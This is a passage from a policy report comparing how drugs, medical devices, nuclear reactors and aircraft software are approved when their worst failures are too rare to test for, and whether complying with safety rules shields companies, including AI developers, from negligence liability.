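(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and

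*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If nobody in a group of 300 has suffered a harm, the risk could still be as high as 1 in 100. Statisticians call this calculation the rule of three.

The number of patients that regulators expect comes from ICH's *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995), a guideline that American, European and Japanese regulators developed with the drug industry. It covers drugs that people take for more than six months for conditions that do not threaten their lives, so it would cover the arthritis pill. The rule of three gives these limits for a harm that nobody in the trials suffered:

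| Patients in the guideline | Length of treatment | Highest plausible risk |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,500 in total | Any | 1 in 500 |
| 600 | Six months | 1 in 200 |
| 300 | Six months | 1 in 100 |
| 100 | One year | 1 in 33 |

According to the guideline, a year without a serious adverse event in the last group, of 100 patients, can provide "reasonable assurance" that the true rate is no greater than 3% (2.95% by exact calculation). Reasonable assurance here evidently means 95% confidence in a stated limit, which is far more definite than anything in auditing standards or SB 1047. The assurance is still modest, since a drug that seriously harmed one user in 40 within a year could meet it. ICH concedes that it chose 100 patients largely as a judgement about what is practical.

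The guideline does not expect trials to characterise harms that affect fewer than 1 patient in 1,000. If the pill causes fatal liver failure in 1 user in 10,000, there is an 86% chance that none of the 1,500 patients will get it. If two million people later take the pill, about 200 of them will die of liver failure.

Trials can also miss an increase in a harm that already occurs without the drug, such as heart attacks. The rule of three works for harms that would otherwise hardly ever happen, where a single case is a warning. Suppose 1% of arthritis patients have a heart attack each year and a pill doubles the rate to 2%. A one-year trial with 750 patients on the pill and 750 on placebo would expect about 15 heart attacks in the first group and seven or eight in the second. A gap of that size can easily arise by chance, and the trial would have only about a one in three chance of finding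 a statistically significant difference. Yet among two million users, the pill would cause 20,000 extra heart attacks a year.

Approval without proof of safety is roughly what happened with Merck's arthritis painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx. The FDA approved it in 1999. Merck withdrew it in 2004, after a long trial found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes among patients taking it as among those taking a placebo.

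ICH's standard numbers are a starting point. The guideline calls for larger or longer studies only when somebody has a reason to worry: animal tests or related drugs suggest a late-developing harm, the drug may add to a risk that patients already face, or its benefit is small.

All these calculations also assume that trial patients resemble later users. If the company keeps people with weak livers out of its trials, the absence of serious harm in those trials is little evidence of how the pill will affect them. This is partly why the FDA wants companies to justify every exclusion.

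### Problems found after approval

The best-known count of safety problems found after approval comes from *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017). It followed all 222 new drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. Of these, 71 (32%) were withdrawn over safety, were the subject of a public safety communication from the FDA, or received a new boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a US drug label. The median time from approval to the first such event was 4.2 years.

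Of the 123 events, 61 were boxed warnings, 59 were safety communications and only three were withdrawals. In most cases the FDA had learned of a risk that doctors needed to know about, but still thought the drug worth having for some patients, so the events do not mean that it was wrong to approve the affected third of its drugs. The count leaves out any harm that nobody had yet connected to a drug.

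Safety events were about twice as frequent among drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA can grant on early signs that a drug is likely to help. They were also about twice as frequent among drugs that the agency approved close to its review deadline. Reviewers may have rushed to meet the deadline, or drugs with difficult data may take longer to review. Drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer events than others, so a quick review is not necessarily careless.

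More recent studies cover narrower groups of drugs. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* examined 52 cancer drugs from 2011 to 2020 and found later safety actions for 36 (69%). *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs*, which covers drugs for rare diseases from 1999 to 2018, also found 69%. Both figures include ordinary additions to the label's warnings, so they don't show that drugs have become more dangerous since Downing's study. Six of the cancer drugs received new boxed warnings, and two left the market over safety. Of the drugs for rare diseases, 14.5% received a new or stronger boxed warning or were suspended.

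The FDA plans for such discoveries and can require a company to carry out further studies after approval. Of 110 new drugs and biological products that it approved from 2009 to 2012, 97 came with at least one such requirement, according to *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics*. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* describes a shift over the past decade or so towards evaluating drugs throughout their time on the market.

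Companies must also report serious unexpected side effects to the FDA within 15 days of learning of them, and doctors and patients can send reports too. These reports are good at revealing strange and rare illnesses but poor at revealing extra heart attacks, because doctors seldom suspect a painkiller when an elderly patient has one. To detect such harms, the agency can compare users with non-users in large databases of health records and insurance claims, or require another trial.

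If a risk proves real, the usual remedy is to change the label. The FDA can add a warning, narrow the approved use or restrict who may prescribe the drug. It must withdraw approval, after offering the company a hearing, if new evidence shows that the drug is unsafe or that the company's case for safety no longer holds. Evidence of the second kind can come from methods that were not available at the time of approval. If the hazard is imminent, the health secretary can suspend approval at once under the U.S. Code and hold the hearing afterwards.

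Marketing of ponatinib, a leukaemia drug, stopped in 2013 because of life-threatening blood clots. The drug returned two months later for a narrower group of patients, for whom the benefits still seemed to outweigh the risk.

### Medical devices

US medical device law uses the phrase "reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness", which the FDA defines in 21 CFR 860.7. Reasonable assurance of safety requires valid scientific evidence that the device's probable health benefits outweigh its probable risks when it is used as intended, with adequate directions and warnings. The evidence must also show no "unreasonable risk of illness or injury". For effectiveness, a significant portion of the target population must get clinically significant results. In an audit, reasonable assurance describes how confident the auditor is, but here it also includes what must be true of the product.

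Valid scientific evidence is broader than the evidence legally required to show that a drug is effective. It can include partially controlled studies, well-documented case histories and experience with a device already on the market. It is broader for practical reasons, since a surgeon cannot easily give half the patients a dummy heart valve, and engineers can test a valve's wear on a bench.

The highest-risk devices, such as replacement heart valves, generally need premarket approval. The manufacturer submits evidence about that particular device, and the FDA decides whether the evidence gives the required assurance. Many simple devices, such as bandages, need no review before sale.

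Moderate-risk devices mostly reach the market through the 510(k) route, named after a section of the drug and device statute. The manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale, and has the same intended use. If the technology differs, the manufacturer must also show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and that the differences raise no new kinds of safety question. In a 1996 lawsuit over a pacemaker, the Supreme Court noted that the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on a full review and 20 on a 510(k) review.

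Equivalence is good evidence of safety only if the predicate is safe. Some predicates were on sale before Congress introduced device review in 1976, and the FDA never examined their safety as it would for premarket approval. A cleared device can also become the predicate for the next one, so small differences can add up to a large one without anyone testing the result on patients. DePuy's ASR XL, a hip implant with a metal ball and a metal socket, reached the US market through 510(k) in 2005. The company recalled it in 2010, after British records showed that about one in eight patients had needed another operation within five years.

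The June 2024 version of SB 1047 contained a similar shortcut, which let a developer claim an exemption for a model no more capable than one that was already exempt. The bill at least compared models by capability, which bears directly on how much harm a model could do. Comparing a new artificial hip with an old one works less well, because a small change in shape or material can cause a new kind of failure.

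### How much of this is procedure?

Completing the required steps does not guarantee approval of a new drug. The statute allows a company and the FDA to agree in writing on a trial's design and size before it starts. Once testing has begun, the FDA can change the agreement only if the company consents or a senior reviewer identifies a substantial scientific issue essential to judging safety or effectiveness. Even if the company runs the trial as agreed, the FDA can still refuse approval if the results are poor.

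The required procedure is also partly a matter of scientific judgement, which the eCFR directs the FDA to use in deciding what kind of data, and how much, a particular drug needs. An official might follow the ICH patient numbers for a painkiller but accept far fewer patients for a drug that treats a fatal childhood disease.

How much a company demonstrates about a drug's safety depends on how common the harm is. It can measure nausea, or any other side effect that appears in several patients out of a hundred, against a placebo, much as it measures pain relief. But it demonstrates almost nothing about a harm that affects 1 user in 10,000. For harms this rare, the FDA accepts that enough people took the drug for long enough, under suitable observation, and that nobody found a reason to investigate further. Approval then comes close to procedural compliance, and the public relies on later monitoring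 to catch mistakes.

That reliance is tolerable because a drug usually injures people one at a time, so doctors can notice a pattern, the FDA can change the label, and patients can stop taking the drug. In Downing's study, the first serious warning took a median of 4.2 years to emerge. A regulator could not wait that long if a product's first failure might kill thousands of people at once.

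## How are reactors and aircraft approved when the worst failures are too rare to test for?

A single failure of a reactor or an airliner can kill hundreds of people or more. To judge that risk in advance, engineers test the parts, calculate how failures could combine, and follow fixed rules where calculation isn't possible. Approval depends on reasoning that no test of the whole machine could confirm.

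### "Adequate protection" from a reactor

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, a reactor may operate only if the licensing agency finds that it will give "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing from the Atomic Energy Commission in 1975. Congress did not define adequate protection. When Commissioner Bradford asked for a definition in 1979, the NRC's general counsel, Bickwit, called its meaning "a recurring issue" in *Adequate Protection of the Health and Safety of the Public*.

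The NRC's main licensing rule, eCFR's *§ 50.57 Issuance of operating license*, requires reasonable assurance that the reactor can run "without endangering the health and safety of the public" and that its owner will comply with the regulations. The rule treats safety and compliance as separate findings, but three court cases show how far a finding of compliance can substitute for a finding of safety.

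*Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961), a U.S. Supreme Court case, concerned an experimental reactor on Lake Erie, about 35 miles from Detroit. The Atomic Energy Commission had let the company start building after finding reasonable assurance that a reactor "of the general type proposed" could operate there safely. Labour unions argued that the commission needed a definitive finding about this particular reactor before construction began. The Court held that the commission could accept less certainty for a building permit, as long as it made the full finding before the reactor ran. "Reasonable assurance" therefore meant different levels of confidence at two stages of the same licensing process.

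Justice Douglas dissented, arguing that once a company has invested millions, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant". The majority answered that the commission had no authority to consider the investment, but that legal limit does not show that the commissioners would be uninfluenced by it. The reactor, Fermi 1, received its operating licence in 1963. Three years later a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and some of the fuel melted, though nobody was hurt.

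By 1975, when the D.C. Circuit decided *Citizens for Safe Power, Inc. v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, the commission had a large body of safety regulations. Opponents of the Maine Yankee plant agreed that it met all of them but disputed that it was safe. They wanted the commission to judge the remaining risk independently of its rules. The court thought it pointless to repeat the work behind the rules for every plant, unless someone produced evidence that a particular plant posed risks the rule-makers had not considered. It also held that the law did not require "absolute or perfect assurances".

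In *Simon*, an auditor's compliance with professional standards was only evidence for the jury to weigh. A reactor owner's compliance carries more legal weight because it creates a presumption of safety that opponents have to rebut. Chief Judge Bazelon agreed with the result in *Citizens for Safe Power* but worried about this presumption, because citizens' groups might be unable to afford the research needed to challenge a rule, and any mistake in the underlying science would carry over into the rules. He thought the hardest risk to allow for was that current scientific understanding "is itself terribly wrong".

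In *North Anna Environmental Coalition v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1976), the D.C. Circuit considered how sure the commission had to be that a reactor site was safe. Excavation for two reactors in Virginia had exposed a geological fault. The regulations treated a fault as dangerous if, among other things, it had moved within the past 35,000 years. Geologists found the weathered rock above the fault undisturbed, which meant the fault had not moved for at least 500,000 years. The reactors' opponents wanted proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The court refused to read this standard into the regulations, reasoning that a rule against "undue risk" allows some risk. The licensing board had equated reasonable assurance with a "clear preponderance of the evidence", but the court did not have to decide whether that was correct because it thought the geology met even the opponents'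 standard.

In August 2011 a magnitude 5.8 earthquake on a different fault, about 11 miles away, shook North Anna harder than its designers had assumed any earthquake would. Both reactors shut down automatically, and inspectors found no significant damage. The earthquake estimate behind the approval was too low, and the plant survived because its engineers had built in spare strength.

The NRC summarised its position in *Staff Requirements*, circulated by Hoyle (1997). Compliance with its regulations "presumptively" assures adequate protection, but the NRC can demand more than they require if it learns of an unforeseen hazard or finds that a known one is substantially more likely than it had thought.

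### From design rules to calculated probabilities

The older regulations require engineers to assume certain accidents and design against them. One such accident is a break in the largest pipe carrying cooling water to the reactor. The owner has to show by calculation that emergency pumps would keep the metal tubes around the fuel below 2,200°F, even if one component of the emergency system also failed. This last condition, called the single-failure criterion, forces designers to include backup components, and an inspector can check whether a design meets it without knowing how likely any of the failures is.

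The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979 exposed the weakness of this method. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the control system had signalled the valve to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was closed. Other instruments misled them into thinking that the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, though little radiation escaped.

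President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny to investigate the accident at Three Mile Island. Its report, *The Need for Change* (1979), found that regulators and industry had concentrated on large pipe breaks and paid too little attention to smaller, likelier faults. Applicants had to analyse only single failures, but this accident combined several failures with human error. The commission also blamed an attitude in which "the satisfaction of regulatory requirements is equated with safety." It thought the regulations had become so voluminous that complying with them could make plants less safe by drawing attention away from the hazards.

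A probabilistic risk assessment handles combinations of failures better. Engineers list the events that could start an accident, trace what happens if each safeguard works or fails, and multiply the probabilities along each path. Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, and either of two emergency pumps can prevent a meltdown. Each pump fails to start one time in 100. If the pumps fail independently, both fail one time in 10,000, and a pipe break causes a meltdown once in 10 million years.

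It matters a great deal whether the pumps fail independently. Suppose that one pump failure in ten has a cause that disables both pumps, such as a flood or a mistake by the same maintenance crew. Both pumps then fail about one time in 900, and a meltdown becomes roughly eleven times as likely. Adding a third pump in the same room would hardly help. Under the older design criteria, which CustomsMobile reproduces, engineers already had to consider "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures" of duplicate equipment, but the probability of such failures is hard to estimate when they have seldom happened.

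The NRC published the first full assessment of this kind in 1975. It estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. It also identified small leaks and human error as major contributors to that risk, four years before the accident at Three Mile Island. An outside review panel found the method useful but thought the study greatly understated its uncertainty.

In 1986 the NRC adopted safety goals, one of which is that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people living nearby already face. NRC staff use a working benchmark of no more than one damaged core in 10,000 reactor-years. According to the NRC (1999), the goals were meant to define "how safe is safe enough", yet several outside groups were still calling for a definition of adequate protection. The goals guide the NRC when it writes rules, but a plant does not break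 the law by missing one.

Operating experience gives only a rough check on the calculations. Commercial reactors worldwide have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and five have suffered major core damage: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is one per 4,000 reactor-years, a worse rate than the American benchmark. The comparison is a little unfair because Chernobyl's design could never have obtained an American licence. But the three Fukushima reactors failed because a single tsunami flooded their backup power, and calculations tend to underestimate shared causes of this kind.

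### The NRC's new rule

Probability has a larger role in Part 53, a set of regulations that the NRC (2026) announced in March as its first new reactor licensing process in decades. Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* says that Part 53 took effect on 29 April and that companies can choose it over the older rules. The older rules assume reactors cooled by ordinary water, but many newer designs use gas, molten salt or liquid metal. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) says that Part 53 drops the single-failure criterion and lets applicants argue for safety from their own analysis of risk. Orrick expects this to give applicants more freedom but more analytical work.

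Reactor approval still uses fixed scenarios. Under eCFR's *§ 53.450 Analysis requirements*, the applicant must use a probabilistic assessment or another systematic evaluation of risk, and update it at least every five years. The applicant must also select some accidents, whatever their probability, and show with cautious assumptions that the plant can bring them to a safe end.

Part 53 does not define how safe is safe enough either. *§ 53.220 Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents* (eCFR) requires the calculated risk to meet objectives "acceptable to" the NRC but gives no number. The final decision under *10 C.F.R. § 53.1387* is still a finding of reasonable assurance, in the same words as before. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, an advocacy group for advanced reactors, accepted in *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) that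 a good risk figure alone would not justify that finding and had to be combined with other safety limits.

The rules are still changing because the president ordered the NRC in May 2025 to license reactors faster. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a further proposal of 553 pages. According to *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (Newsroom America, 2026), the NRC announced in November that its independent advisory committee of reactor experts would concentrate on novel designs and other significant safety issues. This could be a sensible use of scarce experts, but a full investigation and public report by that committee was one of the safeguards the Supreme Court listed in 1961 when it dismissed fears that the commission would give in to pressure.

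### One failure in a billion flight hours

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) comes closer to setting a numerical standard. Its rule for the systems of large aircraft, 14 CFR 25.1309, requires every catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable" and forbids any that could result from a single failure. The numbers are in the FAA's guidance, Advisory Circular 25.1309-1B (2024), which matches the required rarity to the harm:

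| Effect of the failure | Required rarity | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major: much heavier workload for the crew, or a large loss of safety margin | Remote | 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 1 in 1 billion or less |

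Regulators based the one-in-a-billion limit on accident records and a convenient assumption. When they set the figure, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these accidents. Regulators wanted new aircraft to do no worse, which allowed one such accident per 10 million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them, which limited each condition to one occurrence per billion hours.

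No manufacturer could confirm through test flights that a failure rate is below one in a billion per flight hour. By the rule of three, 95% confidence would require about three billion hours without a failure. One aircraft flying day and night would need about 340,000 years to log those hours, and a hundred aircraft would need about 3,400.

For most mechanical and electrical parts, engineers avoid this problem by testing each part to a less demanding standard and calculating the chance that it and its backup both fail. Suppose an aircraft has two hydraulic pumps and needs only one. To show that a pump fails less than once in 100,000 hours, the maker needs 300,000 hours of testing without a failure, which takes about four months with 100 pumps on test benches. If the failures are independent and both pumps work at take-off, the chance of losing both in a one-hour flight is at most 1 in 10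 billion. As with reactors, the argument depends on independence, which engineers can improve by powering the pumps from different engines and running their pipes through different parts of the aircraft.

### Why nobody can measure such reliability in software

Software fails when a situation arises that its designers handled wrongly, not because it wears out, so a second copy of the program will fail in the same way at the same moment. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered the possible ways to measure how reliable a program is. They concluded that testing the finished program takes too long. Extrapolating from the rate at which programmers find and fix faults doesn't work either, because a prediction of one failure in a billion hours would need to be checked against data on that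 scale.

A more promising approach is to have separate teams write different programs for the same task and let the programs vote. The combination may well be safer than a single program, but nobody can show that it is safe enough. It could be reliable enough if each program failed once in 100,000 hours and the failures were independent, but programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of a program written separately at two universities and ran each on a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli pointed out that measuring how often the programs in a real aircraft would fail together would take about as many hours of testing as measuring the failure rate of a single program.

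Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) by asking how much confidence a clean record should give. Suppose a program has run for *t* hours without failing, and the evaluator began with no particular view about its failure rate. On a standard way of representing that ignorance, the chance that it will run for another *s* hours without failing is

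*t* / (*t* + *s*)

After a period of operation without failure, the chance of another failure-free period of the same length is one half. A million hours without failure therefore gives an even chance of another million, but only a 0.1% chance of a billion more.

Evaluators usually know something about a program before they test it, for example that skilled people wrote it and that an earlier version worked well. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that such knowledge counts, but to justify a figure of one in a billion after a feasible test, an evaluator has to be almost that confident before the test begins. Most of the assurance then comes from the earlier evidence, and somebody has to explain how it can support such an extreme figure. Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing way to do this and advised designers not to make safety depend on software of such reliability if they could avoid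 it.

### DO-178C

Aviation regulators approve flight software by examining how its makers developed it. The usual standard is DO-178C, which the industry body RTCA published in 2011 and the FAA accepts as a way of complying with its rules. It has five levels, from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software that cannot affect safety. Level A software must meet 71 objectives, and for 30 of them someone other than the person who did the work must check it.

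Developers first write down what the software must do. They turn this into more detailed requirements and then into code, and they record which requirement each piece of code implements. Reviewers look for code that doesn't trace to any requirement and for requirements that haven't been implemented. Testers then check each requirement and measure how much of the code their tests run.

At level A, testers must show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. Suppose a program allows reverse thrust only if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever. The testers need one case where both conditions hold, one where only the wheels are on the ground, and one where only the lever is pulled. A decision with ten conditions has 1,024 possible combinations, but testers who choose their cases carefully may need as few as 11.

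This is a demanding form of procedural compliance, and it plausibly removes many faults. But no one has shown how to convert the completion of 71 objectives into a failure rate, and RTCA warns users of the standard not to treat a software level as a failure rate. An aircraft's safety assessment may therefore contain measured failure rates for pumps and valves but no comparable figure for the program that controls them. The standard requires more work when a failure would be worse, but there is no evidence that the extra work makes the failure rarer by the required factor.

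The best argument for the aviation software standard is its record. Airliners have depended on software for decades, and crashes in which a program departed from its specification are extremely rare. John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, argued in *New Challenges in Certification for Aircraft Software* (2011) that the approach seems to work but that nobody knows quite why. This makes it risky to drop any part of the process, or to assume that it would work as well for a different kind of software. Because the standard checks software against its requirements, it offers much less protection if the requirements are wrong.

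### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. MCAS used one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, a false sensor reading made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. The crashes killed 346 people.

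One faulty sensor had led to a catastrophe, which 14 CFR 25.1309 seems to forbid outright. Boeing's safety assessment had not applied this prohibition because it rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". The FAA's table allowed such a failure to happen as often as once in 100,000 hours and to result from a single fault.

Boeing chose that rating because it expected pilots to recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that Boeing had tested this expectation in a simulator by making the tail move as MCAS would move it, but without the other warnings that a bad sensor would set off. The Lion Air crew had to deal with a shaking control column and conflicting speed and altitude readings at the same time. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten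 seconds to respond in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic", according to the final report of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020).

MCAS did what its specification required, so better coding or more tests against the specification would not have prevented the crashes. The error was an early misjudgement of how pilots would respond, which determined how much scrutiny all the later work received.

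The House committee reported that Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the 737 MAX had complied with the regulations. It concluded that a system in which a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months was fundamentally flawed. But there is some reason to doubt that the aircraft did comply. An international panel of aviation regulators found in 2019 that Boeing had not assessed MCAS as a complete function and that the FAA had too little information to do so itself. The FAA had also delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA officials who decided what training pilots would need. The 737 MAX therefore shows that an aircraft can be certified as compliant and still have a fatal design, but it is weaker evidence of what the same rules would have achieved with an honest applicant and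 a better-informed regulator.

### What the approvals depend on

Approval without a direct test is most credible where engineers understand the physics. Before certifying a new airliner, the FAA normally expects its wings to withstand 150% of the greatest load they should ever experience in service. In 1995, Boeing bent the wings of a 777 until they broke, at 154% of that load. Engineers can infer a lot about every wing of the same design from one such test, because they can calculate how stress in metal rises with load. Software lacks this regularity, so a program may handle a million inputs correctly and fail on another that differs from one of them by a single digit.

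Designs also have to stay the same long enough for experience to accumulate. A pump's failure record is of little use for predicting how often the pump will fail with a new type of seal. The 737 had been flying since 1967, and Boeing expected pilots to cope with the MAX partly because they had flown earlier models, but that experience was a poor guide to an aircraft with MCAS.

Redundancy protects against failures the designers did not predict, but only if the spare systems are really separate. The DC-10 had three hydraulic systems, and its makers thought the loss of all three practically impossible. In 1989 the rear engine of United Airlines Flight 232 broke apart, and fragments cut the hydraulic lines of all three systems where they ran close together in the tail. The crew steered with the remaining engines and reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa, but more than 100 people died in the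 crash landing.

Regulators can correct such mistakes after an accident. The National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of the FAA, investigates and publishes its findings, and the FAA can order changes to every aircraft of a type. After the Sioux City crash, the FAA required DC-10s to have a valve that preserves some hydraulic fluid if the lines in the tail are cut. Decades of such corrections are part of the reason US passenger airlines went almost 16 years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a crash that killed more than one passenger.

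Reactor accidents are too rare to learn from in this way, so operators have to learn from near misses. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators cut back the emergency cooling, as operators at Three Mile Island did 18 months later. Davis-Besse was running at low power and escaped damage. The Kemeny Commission found that an engineer at the company that designed both reactors had urged it to send operators clearer instructions, but it had not done so by the time of the Three Mile Island accident.

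Identifying a danger correctly helps only if someone acts on it in time. In December 2018, after the Lion Air crash, FAA analysts estimated that the 737 MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if the aircraft wasn't fixed. The FAA let it keep flying while Boeing revised the software, and the Ethiopian Airlines crash followed three months later.

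## Does following the rules protect a company from liability?

Under American law, a company can usually cite its compliance with safety rules in its defence, but a court may still decide that it should have done more, unless legislators have chosen to protect companies that comply. For example, the FAA had certified the Boeing 737 MAX, but families of people who died in the crashes still sued Boeing. In 2021 the company accepted liability for compensating the families of the Ethiopian Airlines victims.

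### Reasonable care after the event

Most American lawsuits over accidental injury rest on negligence, which state judges have developed case by case. The injured person usually has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a kind of harm that the law compensates. According to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), a company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. So an AI developer could have to compensate people who never used its model.

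In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula. In January 1944, workers from a tug had adjusted the ropes that held a row of barges in New York harbour. One barge, the *Anna C*, broke loose and drifted against a tanker, whose propeller pierced the barge's hull. The barge's attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier. If he had been on board, he could have reported the leak, and nearby tugs could have pumped out the water. The barge sank with its cargo of flour, and the court had to decide whether the barge's owner should bear part of the loss.

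Hand compared the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of an accident, P, multiplied by the loss it would cause, L. Leaving out the precaution is careless if

B < P × L

Suppose an attendant costs $200 a day, and the barge and its cargo are worth $500,000. In a busy harbour, leaving the barge unattended might add 1 in 1,000 to the chance that it sinks that day. The expected loss is then $500, so an owner who does without the $200 attendant is careless. On a quiet Sunday the added risk might be only 1 in 10,000. The expected loss is then $50, so the owner may leave the barge unattended. Hand gave no figures, but he held the owner partly responsible because the harbour was crowded with wartime traffic and the accident happened during working hours.

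Judges seldom ask juries to do this calculation. They usually ask jurors what a reasonably careful person would have done, and the formula mainly shows which facts matter. It works best when accidents are common enough for someone to estimate P.

Suppose an AI developer is considering another three months of tests to see whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon. The tests would cost $50 million, including the cost of delay, and an attack would cause $100 billion of harm.

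| Amount by which the tests lower the chance of an attack | Expected loss avoided | Is it careless to skip the tests? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $1 billion | Yes |
| 1 in 2,000 | $50 million | Borderline |
| 1 in 100,000 | $1 million | No |

There is no record of such attacks to use in choosing a row. Two competent experts could give estimates that differ by a factor of a thousand, and a court would have no accident statistics to help it decide between them.

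The size of the loss is uncertain too. US transport officials have valued a life at roughly $13 million. If a court used that figure for an attack that could kill a million people, the loss would be $13 trillion, and the tests would be worth their cost if they lowered the risk by only 1 in 260,000. With losses this large, the formula can justify almost any precaution, because nobody can show that the precaution lowers the risk by less than the amount required. Hand conceded in 1949 that his rule applied a quantitative test to things that cannot be measured on a common scale.

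A jury would also judge the developer's decision after the attack, and people who know the outcome tend to overestimate how likely it looked beforehand.

### Custom and statute

A company can be liable for carelessness even if it did what everyone else in its industry did. Judge Learned Hand applied this rule in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York in March 1928 when a gale sank two of the barges. Neither tug had a working radio, while other tugs on the same route had heard the weather forecast and taken shelter. The owners argued that tug companies did not generally supply radios, but Hand held them liable because some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

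Some tugs did carry radios, so Hand did not have to condemn a universal practice. Still, later courts have widely accepted his principle. That principle partly answers Mowshowitz's worry that a reckless AI industry would set its own low standard of reasonable care. A victim could argue that all the leading developers had tested too little, although the argument would be much easier to win if at least one had tested more.

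Breaking a safety law can count as negligence by itself, a rule lawyers call negligence per se. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), a car collided at night with a buggy that lacked the lights a statute required. New York's highest court held that driving without them, with no excuse, was negligence, so a jury could not find that the buggy's driver had been careful enough. The rule generally applies only if the legislature meant to protect people like the victim from the kind of harm that occurred.

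Courts do not always treat breaking a rule as negligence. In *Tedla v. Ellman* (1939), a driver hit two pedestrians who were walking on the wrong side of the road because traffic was much heavier on the side the law required. The court excused them, since obeying the rule would have put them in more danger. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a patient sued a practitioner who had treated her without a licence. The court held that the lack of a licence did not show that the treatment was careless. An AI developer that published a required report late might be in a similar position, because the delay would be little evidence of the quality of its safety tests.

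Obeying a law helps a company in court much less than breaking one hurts it. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarises the usual rules in its *Restatements*, which courts often follow but do not have to. Under section 288C of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a company that obeyed a statute or regulation can still be negligent "where a reasonable man would take additional precautions". Under section 4 of the institute's later *Restatement* on product liability, a product that breaks a safety rule is defective with respect to the risks the rule addresses. If the product met the rule, a court should take that into account but may still find it defective.

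The imbalance makes sense if legislators write safety rules as minimums for ordinary cases. A company may know of a danger the legislators did not foresee, as the auditors in *Simon* knew that Continental's president was taking its money.

### Hurwitz and Lu's survey

In *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, Hurwitz and Lu (2026) searched a legal database for decisions about industry standards and liability. They kept 107 relevant cases, involving products that ranged from ladders and forklifts to electrical equipment. They found that complying with a standard almost never settled a case in the defendant's favour, and that failing to comply was rarely enough for the injured person to win.

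Much of the argument in these cases was about whether a jury should hear about the standard at all. Some judges excluded workplace safety rules from suits against manufacturers because the rules applied to employers. In a Mississippi case, a court held that a 1975 engineering standard could not by itself prove what the industry had known in 1974, but a federal appeals court let an expert use a later standard to show that a safer lift design had been feasible. In Pennsylvania, a manufacturer facing a strict liability claim over its design cannot tell the jury that the product met industry standards, because the question is whether the product was defective, not how carefully the company behaved.

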